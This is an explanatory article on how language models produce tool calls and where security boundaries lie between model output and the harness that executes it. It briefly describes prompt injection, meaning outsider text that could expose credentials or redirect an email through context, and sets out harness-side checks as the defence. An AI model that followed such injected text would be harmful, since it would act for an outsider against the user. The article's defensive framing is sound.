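# How language models turn requests into API calls, and where the security boundary lies between model weights and the software that executes them

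## What the model does and what the program around it does

Tool use, also called function calling, connects a large language model to other software so that the model's text can lead to an action, such as searching the web, changing a file, sending an email or making a purchase. A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, starts from the fact that a model alone can only write text. To do anything else, it needs a second program that sends it input, reads its reply, carries out the actions the reply requests and sends back the results.

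Without that second program, the user has to carry out the model's suggestions. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes this pattern, in which the model suggests a list of steps and a person opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email. A person who pastes a suggested email into a mail program has usually read it and can still decide not to send it. When software does the pasting, something else has to decide whether to send the email.

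Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Send the September invoice to our accountant," and a minute later the accountant has it. Several programs took part in sending it, and only one of them was a language model.

### The model and its context

Training sets a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how likely the model is to write each next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, which the software handles as an integer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one round of text generation in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software turns the input text into tokens, the model produces new tokens one after another, and software turns those back into text.

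The model's input, called the *context*, is all the text it receives at one step. This can include the developer's instructions, the user's messages, descriptions of tools and the results of earlier actions. Every model can handle only a limited number of tokens in one round, counting input and output together.

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a model as a learned function from a context *c* to an output *y*. The paper counts a single call to that function as a degenerate agent, one that gives a single answer and performs no external action. The function keeps no record of the conversation, so if the reply to a user's second message is to take account of the first, a program has to supply both. Bolin explains that Codex sends the whole conversation so far with each request, so the requests grow longer as the work goes on.

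### The harness

Engineers call the program around the model the *harness*. It builds the context, reads the model's output, checks and runs the requested actions, and returns the results. A model and a harness working together in a loop form an *agent*. For example, Anthropic's documentation describes Claude Code, its coding agent, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" spread in early 2026 through a series of articles for LangChain, which makes software for building agents. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes that programmers had "test harnesses" well before generative AI. Many people still call the harness a scaffold, and *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses the two words interchangeably.

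Nobody has settled exactly where a harness ends. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) excludes the model's weights and training data, as well as the environment in which the agent acts, which in the invoice case would be the mailbox. Joshi defines the harness more broadly and includes even the window on the user's screen. The boundary between harness and model is also somewhat blurred, because companies train some models together with particular harnesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly separates an "AI model", which turns inputs into outputs, from an "AI system", which adds components such as an interface or content filters to make a usable application.

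The distinction matters for evaluation as well as security. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile-programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% (one task) in one harness and 12% (six tasks) in another. The sixfold ratio deserves little weight because the counts are so small and the comparison did not equalise computing resources. Still, the result shows why a score should be reported with the names of both the model and the harness.

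### One invoice, step by step

The mail service in the example has an *API*, a defined set of requests that one program accepts from another. The assistant's developer has written a short piece of code that sends a message through this API, and wants the model to be able to request it. So the developer offers it as a *tool*: an operation with a name, a description and a list of arguments. A *schema* states in machine-readable form which arguments the tool takes and of what type. In JSON, a common text format for names and values, the definition might look like this:

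```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send an email with one attachment from the user's account.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to":            {"type": "string"},
      "subject":       {"type": "string"},
      "body":          {"type": "string"},
      "attachment_id": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["to", "subject", "body", "attachment_id"]
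  }
}
```

Suppose the developer has also defined `find_contact` and `find_file`, which search the user's address book and documents. The request then goes through these steps.

1. The harness sends the user's sentence and the three tool definitions to the company that runs the model. OpenAI's guide to function calling explains that its servers insert the definitions into the system message, the opening instructions in the context, using a syntax on which the company has trained the model. Developers pay for those tokens as they pay for any other input.

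2. The model writes two tool calls, one to find the accountant and one to find the September invoice. A *tool call* is the model's written request to run a tool with given arguments. Nothing has run yet.

3. The harness runs both lookups. It then makes a second request, containing everything from the first, the model's two calls, and the two results, each with an identifier that ties it to its call.

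4. The context now holds an email address and a file number, and the model writes the call that matters:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "accountant@example.com",
    "subject": "September invoice",
    "body": "Please find the September invoice attached.",
    "attachment_id": "file_0917"
  }
}
```

5. The harness parses this text, finds the developer's code for `send_email` and passes it the four arguments. In OpenAI's sample program this step is a plain list of cases: one for a weather lookup, one for `send_email`, and an error for any name the developer did not provide. The code contacts the mail service, and the email goes out.

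6. The harness adds the mail service's answer to the context and makes a third request. The model writes a sentence telling the user that the accountant has the invoice. This reply contains no tool call, so the loop stops.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same procedure as a loop. Each reply includes a label for why the model stopped writing. While that label is "tool_use", the harness runs the tools and continues. Any other label ends the loop, including those for a finished answer, a refusal, or a reply that reached its length limit. The invoice example takes three requests to the model. Bolin writes that a coding agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user.

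The email went out during step 5, while the model was generating nothing. The closing sentence in step 6 is text the model generates from whatever result the harness placed in the context. Anthropic's documentation explains that Claude never receives the code behind a developer's tool, only the schema and the result. A harness could therefore discard the email, return "sent", and get the same confirmation. For this reason, *What makes a harness a harness* recommends that ordinary code compare an agent's claims with the actual state of the system. Here, that code would check the Sent folder.

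The harness also doesn't have to comply with the model's reply, which Joshi calls "a request, not a decision". Between steps 4 and 5, it can ask the user, alter an argument or refuse.

### Who holds the mail password

A mail service requires callers to prove they have permission with a *credential*, such as a password, key or token. The schema above has no argument for one. In a simple design, the harness keeps the credential, and the developer's code adds it to the API request after the model has finished writing. The model can therefore write a correct `send_email` call without ever receiving the credential, but the call can't send mail without the program that goes with it.

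That separation depends on how engineers design the system, and they can get it wrong. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of the company's hosted agent service that put everything in one container, an isolated software environment on a server, so code written by Claude ran in the same place as the credentials. A prompt injection (text from an outsider that the model follows as if the user had written it) could expose those credentials just by getting Claude to read its own environment.

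Anthropic's engineers responded by moving the tokens for tools that connect to outside services into a vault. The harness passes each call to a proxy, an intermediary program that fetches the matching token from the vault and contacts the service. Even the harness never has access to the token. The invoice would pass from the model to the harness, then to the proxy and the mail service, and only the last two would handle the token.

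### Where the tool's code runs

Anthropic's documentation states that "the model never runs anything on its own," and it classifies tools by whose computer runs the code.

| Tool | Who writes the schema | Who runs the code | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tool | The developer | The developer's program | `send_email`, a database query |
| Tool with a published schema | Anthropic | The developer's program | Shell commands, file editing, control of a browser |
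| Server-run tool | Anthropic | Anthropic's servers | Web search, fetching a web page, running code in Anthropic's sandbox |

According to Anthropic, tools that developers define themselves, such as the invoice tool, account for the vast majority of the traffic. When a tool uses a schema published by Anthropic, the developer's machine still executes the call. Claude calls such a tool more reliably than a home-made equivalent because Anthropic has optimised Claude's weights on thousands of successful runs with that exact definition.

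Server-run tools shift control from the developer to Anthropic, whose harness sits between the model and the action. One request from the developer's program may set off several web searches on Anthropic's side, and these have usually finished by the time the reply arrives with a record of them. A check in the developer's own harness then comes too late to stop them, so the developer's control lies mostly in deciding beforehand whether to enable the tool.

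A single agent can combine tools that run in different places. Bolin's sample tool list from Codex includes a command line on the user's computer, a web search on OpenAI's servers, and a weather service that an outside program supplies. The model receives all three in one list, but their protections differ. Codex's sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses that commands can reach, covers only Codex's own command-line tool, so the outside program has to provide its own safeguards.

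### What MCP standardises

Codex connects to that weather service through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting harnesses to tools that other programs run. Before there was such a standard, the maker of each assistant had to write a separate connector for each service. The official MCP introduction compares the protocol to a USB-C port and lists Claude, ChatGPT and the code editors Visual Studio Code and Cursor among the products that support it.

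In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server is the program that offers tools, a host is the application that contains the model, and a client is the connector inside the host. The protocol's page on tools specifies how a client requests the list of available tools, what each definition contains (a name and an input schema, usually with a description), how the client calls a tool, and how results and errors come back. If a mail company publishes an MCP server with a `send_email` tool, any harness that supports the protocol can find the tool and call it. The model writes a tool call as before, and the harness translates it into an MCP message.

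The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), dated 28 July 2026, makes every message self-contained. Each message carries the protocol version and the sender's identity, so the sender does not have to open a session first. The release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the protocol's main software libraries. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the figure above 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. Downloads measure use only loosely, but few agent developers can now ignore the protocol.

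The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how to make a call, but not how to decide whether to make it. Its specification states that hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but this "must" is in lower case, and under the specification's own convention such words carry their formal force only in capitals. The page on tools uses capitals for a weaker requirement, that there SHOULD always be a human able to deny a call. The specification also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so enforcement falls to whoever builds the host and the server.

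### What counts as a security boundary

A *security boundary* is a line where a mechanism enforces a rule no matter what the party on the other side does. The idea comes from ordinary computer security. Microsoft gives the classic example of the kernel, the core of the operating system, in its criteria for fixing flaws in Windows. A program without administrator rights cannot read or change the kernel's code and data, regardless of how it was written, and Microsoft commits to fixing serious flaws that break this rule.

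Microsoft also lists protections that don't meet this standard. One is User Account Control, the Windows prompt that asks for an administrator's consent before a system-wide change. It blocks many unwanted changes, but by default Microsoft doesn't issue a security update when someone finds a way around it. *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, says Microsoft gave up on treating the feature as a boundary before releasing it, after an internal team showed that the company could not defend it as one. Microsoft released it anyway because it was still useful.

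A developer might instruct an assistant never to email anyone outside the company and its accountant. That instruction joins the user's message and the contents of any opened files in the model's context, where it makes some outputs less likely. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Gertler and colleagues likewise class such guidance as text given to the model, and hold that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion.

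Such a control can go in the harness, because the model only writes text and the harness sends the email. The harness can compare the `to` field with a list of approved addresses and block the call if there is no match, whatever the model has written. But if the harness runs every well-formed call, anyone who can influence the model's text can send mail from the user's account.

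## How models are trained to write API calls

A harness can run a call only if it can parse the text, recognise the tool's name and find arguments of the right type. A model pretrained only on web pages, books and code can often imitate a pattern of calls in its prompt, but it has had little practice in choosing one tool from a list, or in calling none when no tool fits. In *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) sort the remedies into changing the prompt, adjusting the weights with worked examples, and adjusting the weights with rewards. They expect production systems to combine all three.

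### ReAct and Toolformer

ReAct (2022) changed only the prompt. It had a model cycle through a written thought, an action such as a search, and the observation that the action returned, until it reached an answer. The invoice example follows much the same loop. The method works with a new tool immediately because it needs no retraining. Hu and colleagues list its drawbacks as delay, token use, and a tendency to break down in long runs.

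Toolformer (2023) trained a model's weights to produce API calls. It had a language model insert calls into ordinary text, ran them, and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. Training on the annotated text then taught the model when to call a calculator or a search engine. The experiment used only a handful of tools, whereas software developers choose among thousands of APIs, many of them nearly alike, whose documentation keeps changing.

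### Gorilla's training examples

Patil, Zhang and colleagues, in *Gorilla*, took on a catalogue of that kind. Their paper circulated in 2023 and appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. Every API in it loads a machine-learning model from one of three public collections: 925 from HuggingFace, 626 from TensorFlow Hub and 94 from Torch Hub, 1,645 in all. One line of Python is enough to load an image classifier:

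```python
torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision:v0.10.0', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)
```

The syntax of an API call is easy, but choosing the names to put between the quotation marks is hard when, for example, the user has said only that they are going to the zoo and want to track animals.

The researchers converted each model's documentation into a JSON record containing the call, its arguments, a description and any performance figures. They wrote 18 example pairs by hand, each matching a request with the call that answers it, and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate the rest. For each API, they gave GPT-4 the documentation and three of the examples, and told it to write ten realistic requests without mentioning the API's name. This produced 16,450 pairs.

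The researchers created Gorilla by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion weights, on these pairs. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Here it adjusted the weights so that the model was likely to follow a request with the matching call.

### Retriever-aware training

A model that has memorised an API catalogue becomes outdated when the catalogue changes. Gorilla can therefore also use a retriever, a search program that finds the API record closest to the user's request and adds it to the prompt. Retrievers often pick the wrong record, and a model that always follows the retrieved record will then write the wrong call.

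Patil and colleagues use a method they call *retriever-aware training*. During fine-tuning, they add a retrieved record to each request, with a line telling the model to use it for reference. The record may be wrong, but the target output is always the correct call. In principle, the model learns to copy from the record when it fits the request and to rely on its own knowledge otherwise.

In one example from the Gorilla paper, a user asks for a tool that removes the background from an image. Gorilla normally answers with a network called FCN built on ResNet-50. When given a record for a version built on ResNet-101, which appeared elsewhere in its training, it switches to that version. When the record mentions "ResNet-60", which never appeared in its training, it stays with ResNet-50.

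### Correct, wrong and invented calls

The researchers grade these answers by comparing syntax trees rather than running the code, because dozens of models can classify an image and a badly chosen one still runs. A parser turns the language model's line of code into a tree, with the function at the top and its arguments below. The scoring program then searches the APIs in the dataset for the same branches, matching the function and the arguments that identify the chosen model but ignoring optional ones such as `pretrained=True`.

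An answer is correct if it matches the API that the request called for. If it uses a real API wrongly, or picks the wrong one, it counts as an error. If it matches nothing in the dataset, the researchers call it a hallucination, meaning that the model has invented a tool. The three shares add up to 100%. These are the results for HuggingFace:

| Documentation in the prompt | Gorilla: correct | Gorilla: wrong | Gorilla: invented | GPT-4: correct |
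|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.68% | 17.36% | 10.95% | 19.80% |
| Best match from a keyword search | 17.03% | 76.55% | 6.42% | 16.48% |
| Best match from a search by meaning | 47.46% | 44.36% | 8.19% | 44.58% |
| The right record | 91.26% | 1.66% | 7.08% | 85.07% |

A bad document does not fully explain the fall from 71.68% to 17.03%, because the table covers two versions of Gorilla. The researchers trained the version in the first row without documentation and the version in the other rows with it. When they gave the second version no documentation, it got no calls right and invented nearly all of them.

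That second model also got little practice at recognizing wrong documents. The method allows for wrong records, but in the experiment behind these numbers an "oracle" always supplied the right record during training, so the model learned to rely on what it was given. When the documents came from a keyword search, it rarely invented an API (6.42%, against 46.46% for the Gorilla trained without documents), but in three cases out of four it called a real API that was the wrong one. The experiment therefore supports training a model to read documentation, but provides much less evidence about training it to judge whether a document is the right one.

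The comparison with GPT-4 also needs care. HuggingFace hosts too many models for the dataset to be complete, so the researchers required the other language models only to name the right domain, such as image classification, while Gorilla had to produce the matching call. GPT-4 did worse despite its easier test, but the size of the gap means little because the tests differed. The researchers also split the request–call pairs, not the APIs, between training and testing, so Gorilla had probably trained on other requests for the APIs in its test. A second comparison in the same paper puts Gorilla's score without documentation at 58.05% instead of 71.68%.

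Torch Hub gives a fairer comparison because every model took the same test there. Without documentation, Gorilla scored 59.13% and GPT-4 scored 38.70%. With the right record in the prompt, they scored 67.20% and 66.12%. Fine-tuning had mostly added knowledge of the catalogue, which a general model could get from a good document in its prompt. Developers now mostly put the tool definitions in the context and rely on the weights only for the ability to read them.

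To check the scoring, the researchers randomly sampled 100 of Gorilla's answers. Seventy-eight named the right API, according to both the syntax-tree test and human judgement, and 72 ran. The researchers attribute the difference to outside factors and to the supporting code Gorilla writes around a call, such as code that installs packages. Running calls was secondary in this work, and the group later built a separate execution engine, GoEX, to do it.

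### More APIs and checked examples

ToolLLM, also from 2023, extended fine-tuning to more than 16,000 real web APIs. People can't write examples for that many APIs, so a stronger model has to write them, and its mistakes end up in the training data. A generated call may lack an argument, or it may be well formed but fetch the weather for the wrong city.

APIGen (2024) therefore filtered its synthetic examples. In *PluginEval*, Xu, Julius and colleagues (2026) describe the checks that such pipelines combine. A program tests whether the call has the right structure, the software executes it, and a language model judges whether the result answers the request. When Xu and colleagues built their own dataset, they found that without the last check, 78% of the irrelevant results in their test got through. The calls behind those results had the right structure and ran without errors.

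Salesforce used APIGen's data to train models in its xLAM family, which was released in 2024 and builds on existing open language models. Other groups worked on the side effects of such specialisation. Hu and colleagues mention NexusRaven, which was trained to use tools it had never seen, and AgentTuning, which aimed to preserve a model's general reasoning while teaching it to act.

### Rewards for finished tasks

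Worked examples mostly show tasks going well, so even with better filtering, the model gets little practice responding when a search returns nothing or a service rejects an argument.

Since about 2024, developers have added reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task in a test environment with working or simulated tools. A program scores the outcome, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. The model can learn sequences of calls that nobody wrote for it, including ways to recover from its own mistakes. Hu and colleagues describe ReTool, which used rewards to teach a model when it could answer without a tool, and Search-R1, which trained reasoning and searching together.

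If an attempt succeeds after twenty calls, the score alone doesn't show which calls helped, so a simple training method reinforces all of them, including the wasted ones. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. TRICE, one system in the survey, is designed to strengthen the steps that contributed to the right answer and suppress the others, but Hu and colleagues still list long chains of calls as an open problem.

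Reinforcement learning also needs an environment where the model can practise. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, consider it impractical to train one model on many kinds of task at once, because each kind needs its own environment and scoring running in parallel. They describe an industry workaround in which developers train separate specialist models from the same starting model and then merge their weights.

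OpenAI and Anthropic also train their models on their own tool formats.

### What "large action model" means

The start-up Rabbit popularised this phrase in January 2024 as its name for the software behind the r1, a handheld device that was supposed to operate apps through their ordinary screens after learning from people who used them. Salesforce adopted the phrase for xLAM, whose models write function calls. Producing structured text for an API has little in common technically with clicking through an interface made for people.

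The phrase does not identify a separate kind of neural network in either case. An xLAM model takes in and produces tokens, like the language model it was trained from, and a harness still has to run its calls. Yuan and colleagues studied a comparable case, ToolRL, which its developers had trained from the general chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using reinforcement learning to teach it to select and use tools. Training had changed 46.2% of the weights but not the architecture. Yuan and colleagues also merged ToolRL with a coding specialist and a long-memory specialist into one model, which on average did better than the specialists in their own fields.

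General models now also do much of the work that specialist models were built for. In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested nine general models in a home-automation system that turns requests into commands for lamps and other devices. Gemma4 12B, which is small enough to run locally, got 95.7% of 116 requests exactly right, compared with 99.1% for Anthropic's much larger Claude Sonnet 5. The term "large action model" is best read as describing what a company wants its model to do.

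### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

The standard test of how well models write API calls developed from Gorilla. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) keeps Gorilla's syntax-tree comparison, which can grade calls to thousands of functions without running them. It adds requests that need several calls, requests in several programming languages, and requests for which the model should not call any function.

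According to Salesforce's summary of the benchmark's history, version 1 introduced the tree comparison, and version 2 added APIs and prompts from companies and hobbyists. Version 3 added multi-turn conversations, in which the scorer tracks the state of a simulated system. The current version 4, which the Gorilla project announced on 17 July 2025, adds web search, memory, and a test of how much a model's score depends on prompt format. Agentic tasks count for 40% of the version 4 total and multi-turn conversations for 30%, while three groups of single-turn questions make up the remaining 30%.

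In August 2026, two research teams published results from their own BFCL runs with 2026 models, which are not official leaderboard scores. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) used 309 single-turn questions from version 4 and had each model answer once in JSON and once as a short Python script. Xu and colleagues ran BFCL for comparison with their own benchmark.

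| Model | Xu and colleagues | Patel and colleagues, JSON | Patel and colleagues, Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.9% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6% | 79.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | – | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | – | 76.1% | 80.3% |
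| GPT-5.6-Sol | – | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | – | 73.5% | 84.1% |

GPT-5.4 is the only model in both tests, and its two scores differ by more than ten points. This gap is wider than the one between the leading models in either test, so a BFCL score without its exact set-up is weak evidence of which model is better. The margins of error in Patel and colleagues' runs are four to five points.

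GPT-5.4-mini dropped from 79.3% to 55.0% with Python, and the older GPT-4o fell by a similar amount, for a reason unrelated to choosing tools. Both tended to write the two characters `\n` where the script needed an actual new line, which crashed any script longer than one line. This looks more like a product of some training runs than the divide between older and newer generations that Patel and colleagues see in their results. GPT-5 didn't have the problem, though it came out seven months before GPT-5.4-mini, which is from March 2026.

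Benchmark grading is sometimes unreliable. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts read the full record of 496 runs from four tool-calling benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 cases, including 40 of the 200 from BFCL version 4. Some reference answers were wrong. In other cases, the scorer accepted only one method, although the model had reached the same result by another. Scores can also vary between evaluations when a language model is the judge. On LiveMCPBench, 23 evaluations of the same set-up gave scores between 57.9% and 76.8%. With about a fifth of the reviewed verdicts in doubt, a two-point lead on a leaderboard is no reason to switch models.

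### When the right answer is no call

According to Xu and colleagues, a model making a tool call must correctly decide, in order, whether the request needs a tool, whether a particular tool can do the job, and whether the request contains enough information to fill in the arguments. A model can write a correctly formed call even when the request doesn't need a tool.

One benchmark has 3,000 requests in Chinese, including 500 traps where the model should not call a tool. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the requests that needed tools, completing 67.6% of them, but it also made a call in 29% of the traps. GPT-5.4 failed to call necessary tools in 34% of cases and called unnecessary ones in 33%. Dates and time spans were the most common source of wrong arguments for all five models tested.

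The difficulty of the requests affected completion rates more than the choice of model. The models completed between 74.5% and 93.9% of easy requests, but none completed more than 10.8% of hard ones, which take at least two steps of inference to work out. When Xu and colleagues raised the share of easy requests from 40% to 60%, every model's completion rate rose by 15 to 21 percentage points. A benchmark's designers can therefore change the overall score substantially without changing the models.

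The home-automation test by Kasnesis and colleagues included requests for devices that the house didn't have, so any command sent in response was needless. One small model, Gemma4 E2B, sent a command in 87.2% of these cases. The smallest model in the test, Qwen3.5 0.8B, never did, but it returned an empty list for every request, including those the house could carry out.

Across all models, 53 of the 70 commands sent in response to impossible requests named a real device in the house, but not the one the user meant. A harness that checks names against its list of devices would have passed all 53. Constrained decoding, which restricts the model's output to permitted forms, would have passed them too.

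### From one call to fifty

An agent's task rarely ends with one call. If a model gets each call right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task, then the chance of finishing *n* calls without an error is *pⁿ*. For a model that is right 99% of the time,

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

A model that gets 99% of its API calls right would fail about two in five tasks that require fifty correct calls. At 95% per call, it would finish fewer than 8% of those tasks, and to finish 90% of them it would need to get about 99.8% of calls right. On a single-call test, models that score 99% and 99.8% look almost the same.

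The formula is useful as a warning that errors compound, but it predicts poorly because its assumptions seldom hold. One problem is that a benchmark score can't be used as *p*. GPT-5.6-Terra answered 73.5% of Patel and colleagues' single-turn questions correctly in JSON. If it were that reliable on every call, it would complete a chain of ten about 5% of the time. But it completed 98.1% of the 52 chains of 2 to 20 calls on which Patel and colleagues tested it. The single-turn questions are a different and partly harder set, their scorer sometimes makes mistakes, and the model's errors cluster on difficult questions.

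Agents can also recover from invalid calls. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) replayed runs from 200 multi-turn BFCL tasks and recorded the first invalid call in each, meaning the first that the simulated system rejected. GPT-5.4, working from an unchecked plan it had written beforehand, finished 94% of the tasks, but only 47% of its runs were free of invalid calls. Of the 106 runs that contained at least one, 88% still succeeded.

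The chance of success therefore has two parts. Let *q* be the share of runs without an invalid call, *s* the success rate among those runs, and *r* the success rate among the rest:

P(success) = *qs* + (1 − *q*)*r*.

Llama-4 Maverick, a weaker model from Meta, succeeded mostly by recovering from invalid calls. With the same kind of plan, only 10 of its 200 runs had no invalid calls. All 10 succeeded, as did 138 of the other 190, for an overall success rate of 74%.

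When a second step checked GPT-5.4's plan before any call was sent, the share of clean runs doubled to 94%. The success rate stayed at 94%, so measuring only finished tasks would miss the improvement. The benefit didn't carry over reliably to a third benchmark, which covers airline and retail customer service, possibly because a customer's replies can make a plan outdated.

*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) describes a kind of failure that these counts would all miss, in which each call is valid but the sequence makes no progress. In one case, a coding agent ran the same search three times in a row and moved on to testing its code only after a monitoring program added a reminder to its context.

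An agent can recover from a mistake only if it finds out that something is wrong. A mail service will reject an attachment number that doesn't exist, and the model can look up the file again. But if the model attaches the August invoice instead of the September one, or picks the wrong accountant from two with the same surname, the service accepts the call and reports success. Rezaeian and colleagues would count that call as executable, but they caution that executable calls can still differ from what the user intended.

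## How a sentence becomes a call the software can run

At step 4 of the invoice example, the context holds the accountant's address and the file number, and the model writes a `send_email` call. The serving software runs the model and picks each token, and the harness receives the finished call and carries it out. These two programs often run on different companies' computers, and either can limit what the call contains.

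### From a schema to the model's input

The developer writes the definition of `send_email` as a JSON schema, but the model may receive it in another form. OpenAI (2025) published the whole format, called Harmony, for gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Software rewrites each schema as a declaration in the style of TypeScript, a programming language, and places it in the developer's message near the start of the context:

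```typescript
namespace functions {

// Send an email with one attachment from the user's account.
type send_email = (_: {
to: string,
subject: string,
body: string,
attachment_id: string,
}) => any;

} // namespace functions
```

The declaration gives the function's return type as `any`, so it describes only the inputs. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on this format and warns that the models will not work correctly without it.

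Claude gets a different prompt, which, according to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's servers assemble from formatting instructions, the tool definitions in JSON Schema and the developer's own instructions. A developer can give both companies nearly the same definition without dealing with either format.

Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences per tool. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) treats even the names of a schema's fields as a kind of instruction. But like other instructions in the context, this wording enforces nothing, and the `to` field still accepts any string.

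### From tokens to a function

In Harmony, a call is a message with an addressee. The model's raw output for the invoice would look like this, with the special tokens described in words and line breaks added:

```text
(channel marker) commentary to=functions.send_email
(data-type marker) json
(content marker) {"to":"accountant@example.com",
"subject":"September invoice",
"body":"Please find the September invoice attached.",
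"attachment_id":"file_0917"}
(call marker)
```

The call marker is a single token, number 200012 in the model's vocabulary, and the model generates it the same way it generates a word. When it appears, the serving software stops generating. A parser then splits the text at the markers, takes the function's name from the header and the arguments from the content, and produces an object that ordinary code can use:

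```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_7f3a",
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": "{\"to\":\"accountant@example.com\",\"subject\":\"September invoice\",\"body\":\"Please find the September invoice attached.\",\"attachment_id\":\"file_0917\"}"
}
```

The raw text contains no identifier, so the software adds one, which the harness later attaches to the result. OpenAI's API delivers the arguments as a string that the harness has to parse a second time, while Anthropic's delivers them as an object. The harness then runs the matching function, as in step 5 of the invoice example.

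### Where parsing goes wrong

Models sometimes wrap a call in extra text. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), a benchmark for models with fewer than two billion weights, used a lenient parser that removes code-block markers, takes everything from the first opening brace to the last closing brace, and tries to read it as JSON. This recovers a call that follows an introductory sentence. If the model writes two calls, though, the parser takes both and any text between them as one piece, which isn't valid JSON.

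The benchmark's original measure of success also did not count extra arguments as errors, so a `send_email` call with an unrequested `bcc` address could have counted as fully correct. The paper therefore reports a stricter score as well.

Even a format the model was trained on leaves some ambiguity for the parser. Harmony allows the addressee in either of two places in the header, and a model may omit the `functions.` prefix. When the prefix is missing, vLLM, an open-source serving program, can check the name against a list of the developer's functions to distinguish a call to one of them from a call to an MCP tool.

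When an argument is missing, the harness can return an error message instead of a result. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* says Claude will retry two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. These retries are harmless because no email has been sent.

A retry after a lost reply is more dangerous. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) considers a valid call that takes effect but whose confirmation never arrives. The harness gets only a timeout, as it would if the request had failed, so a second attempt might send the invoice twice. Better reasoning can't distinguish the two cases, because the context is the same in both. The service can help by recognising and ignoring repeated requests. In Wang's tests with three model families, interfaces with safeguards of this kind cut duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points.

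### Constrained decoding

The serving software can also prevent malformed calls from the start. In *constrained decoding*, it compiles the schema into a grammar and works out, at each step, which tokens could still lead to a valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. If *p(t)* is the model's probability for token *t*, and *A* is the set of allowed tokens, then

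p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summed over all u in A, if t is in A;

p′(t) = 0 if it is not.

Suppose the model has reached the `to` field and gives the accountant's address a probability of 0.97 and a stranger's 0.03. For simplicity, assume each address is a single token. A schema that requires only a string allows both addresses, so enforcing it leaves their probabilities unchanged. If the software picks tokens at random according to these probabilities, about three invoices in a hundred go to the stranger.

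The developer can instead list the permitted addresses, here just one:

```json
"to": {"type": "string", "enum": ["accountant@example.com"]}
```

Now *A* contains only the accountant's address, and its probability becomes 0.97 / 0.97 = 1. If hostile text in the context had raised the probability of the stranger's address to 0.99, the accountant's would still become 0.01 / 0.01 = 1. The protection depends on who writes the list, because a list that the harness compiled from incoming mail could include the stranger's address.

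Real addresses take several tokens, so ruling out tokens one at a time can make a permitted address much more likely than it was under the model's own probabilities. Suppose the list permits the accountant and `alice@example.com`, and the model gives the accountant 0.40, Alice 0.06 and `alan@example.com`, who is not on the list, 0.54. Alice's and Alan's addresses both begin with the token "al", which therefore has a probability of 0.60. The software has to allow that token because it could lead to Alice. At the next token it rules out Alan, which leaves only Alice, so she receives 60% of the emails. If the software had discarded whole addresses and rescaled the rest, she would have received 0.06 / 0.46, or about 13%.

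*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the two methods agree only when every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid output. In the example, the email was most probably meant for Alan. A check on the finished call would have blocked it, but the token-by-token mask turns it into a valid email to Alice.

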